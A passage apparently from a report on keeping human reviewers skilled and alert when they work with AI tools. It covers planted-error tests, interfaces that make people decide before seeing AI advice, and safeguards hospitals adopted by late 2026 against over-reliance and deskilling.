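Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, because people tend to overlook things they rarely see. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching cluttered images missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback reduced these misses, mainly by making people readier to report a target, which also produces more false alarms. The study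 did not show that people became better at telling a target from a harmless object.

A useful test needs a lot of cases. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 cases with errors and 100 without would measure a typical reviewer's $d'$ score with a standard error of about 0.25. For a reviewer who catches 50 percent of errors at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, that means

$$\Phi(\pm 1.96 \times 0.25) \approx 31\% \text{ to } 69\%.$$

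The test could hardly distinguish a reviewer who catches a third of errors from one who catches two thirds. With 400 clean cases, the range narrows to about 38 to 62 percent. A hospital would have to pool results across staff or repeat the test for years to notice a gradual decline.

Experts also have to confirm that the other cases are sound, and someone has to make sure no planted error reaches a patient or customer. The main objection is that reviewers get better at finding the errors their managers think of planting, which would not include a new kind of AI failure. Staff may also resent being tricked, particularly if managers use the results to discipline them rather than to decide who needs more practice.

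### Deciding before the AI answers

An interface can make users record their own judgment before it shows them the AI's. They then practise on every case, and the people they serve still benefit from the AI. Users can also compare their judgment with the AI's, and a disagreement prompts them to look again.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 online participants to choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some saw an AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation or a statement of how confident the AI was. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it. Taken together, these three designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions, though they still accepted some.

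People disliked being made to think, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance. The designs also mainly helped people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, so such designs may do least for the reviewers who most need them. A company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would tend to pick one that encourages deference to the AI.

Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they found it less useful. Committing to an answer apparently made people attached to it. That helps when the AI is wrong, but as the AI improves, the person will more often be wrong when the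 two disagree.

People who decide before seeing AI advice can still abandon a correct judgment. The dermatology physicians who used CORA always answered before seeing its advice, but they still gave up about a third of their correct answers when that advice was wrong.

Having people judge first also removes much of the time saving. If radiologists had to judge every scan before seeing the AI's advice, a clinic would lose most of the reduction in reading work seen in the Swedish trial. Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, recommends adding "cognitive friction" only at high-risk steps. This would take less time, but someone must know in advance which steps are risky. None of these experiments tested whether people who decide first remain more skilled a year later.

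### Which ability each measure protects

| Measure | Ability it mainly protects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kamaishi's lessons | Being willing to act | One city, no control group |
| Single-person drills | Doing the task | No test of later evacuation |
| Disaster response switch | Being willing to act | No controlled trial |
| Salvadoran committees | Spotting an error and being willing to act | One storm, no comparison town |
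| Required manual practice | Doing the task | Pilots with more and less recent practice |
| AI-free periods | Doing the task | Plausibility only |
| Simulation | Doing the task | Comparisons with ordinary clinical training |
| Planted errors | Spotting an error | Controlled laboratory tests of visual search |
| Deciding first | Spotting an error | Controlled experiments on immediate decisions |

The disaster measures with the most striking results have no control groups, while the controlled experiments are short and mostly involve artificial tasks. The experiments didn't necessarily find the better measures, because researchers can easily randomise which interface people use but find it almost impossible to randomise who faces a tsunami.

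None of the workplace measures does much to make people more willing to act when they think something is wrong, even though errors can get through when they don't. Casner's pilots said their airspeed reading was wrong but kept following it. Organisations could test this willingness by planting errors that reviewers have to stop, not just flag, despite a deadline or a superior's instruction. They would also have to support staff who stop something that turns out to be correct, or people would soon learn not to intervene.

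### What hospitals had adopted by late 2026

Hospitals have begun to act without waiting for trials of these measures. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, October 2026) describes hospitals adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?* reports research suggesting that overusing AI can hurt critical thinking, clinical skills and creativity.

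The Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York has one of the clearest rules. According to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*, staff must be able to do a task without an AI tool before they may use the tool for it. This protects against never-skilling. It does less about deskilling unless the hospital tests people again, because someone who qualifies in 2026 may be out of practice by 2030. Banner Health, a hospital system based in Arizona, scrutinises every AI tool before trainees get it, according to its head of academic programmes in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026).

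Some other hospitals now design a way to turn an AI tool off before they launch it, Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems*. Staff can then stop a faulty system, but they still have to notice the fault and do the work themselves afterwards. A commentary published by HFMA, an American association for healthcare finance, argues that hospitals should plan and train for working without AI, just as they keep generators for power cuts.

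Checks seem to become rarer once a tool is in use. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all of the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal arrangement for doctors to keep overseeing the system after launch, though some may have had one. Hospitals would need to measure doctors' skill after launch, because that is when it fades.

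Hospital leaders also disagree about how much skill to preserve. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) covers a conference where Eric Poon of Duke Health said that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable" and asked which skills clinicians need to retain. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, recalled worrying that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He said that 15 or 20 years later they no longer need to, because the newer techniques can deal with many of those complications. AI may likewise make some of today's skills unnecessary. But until the newer surgical techniques could handle a complication, patients who had it still needed a surgeon who knew how to open an abdomen.
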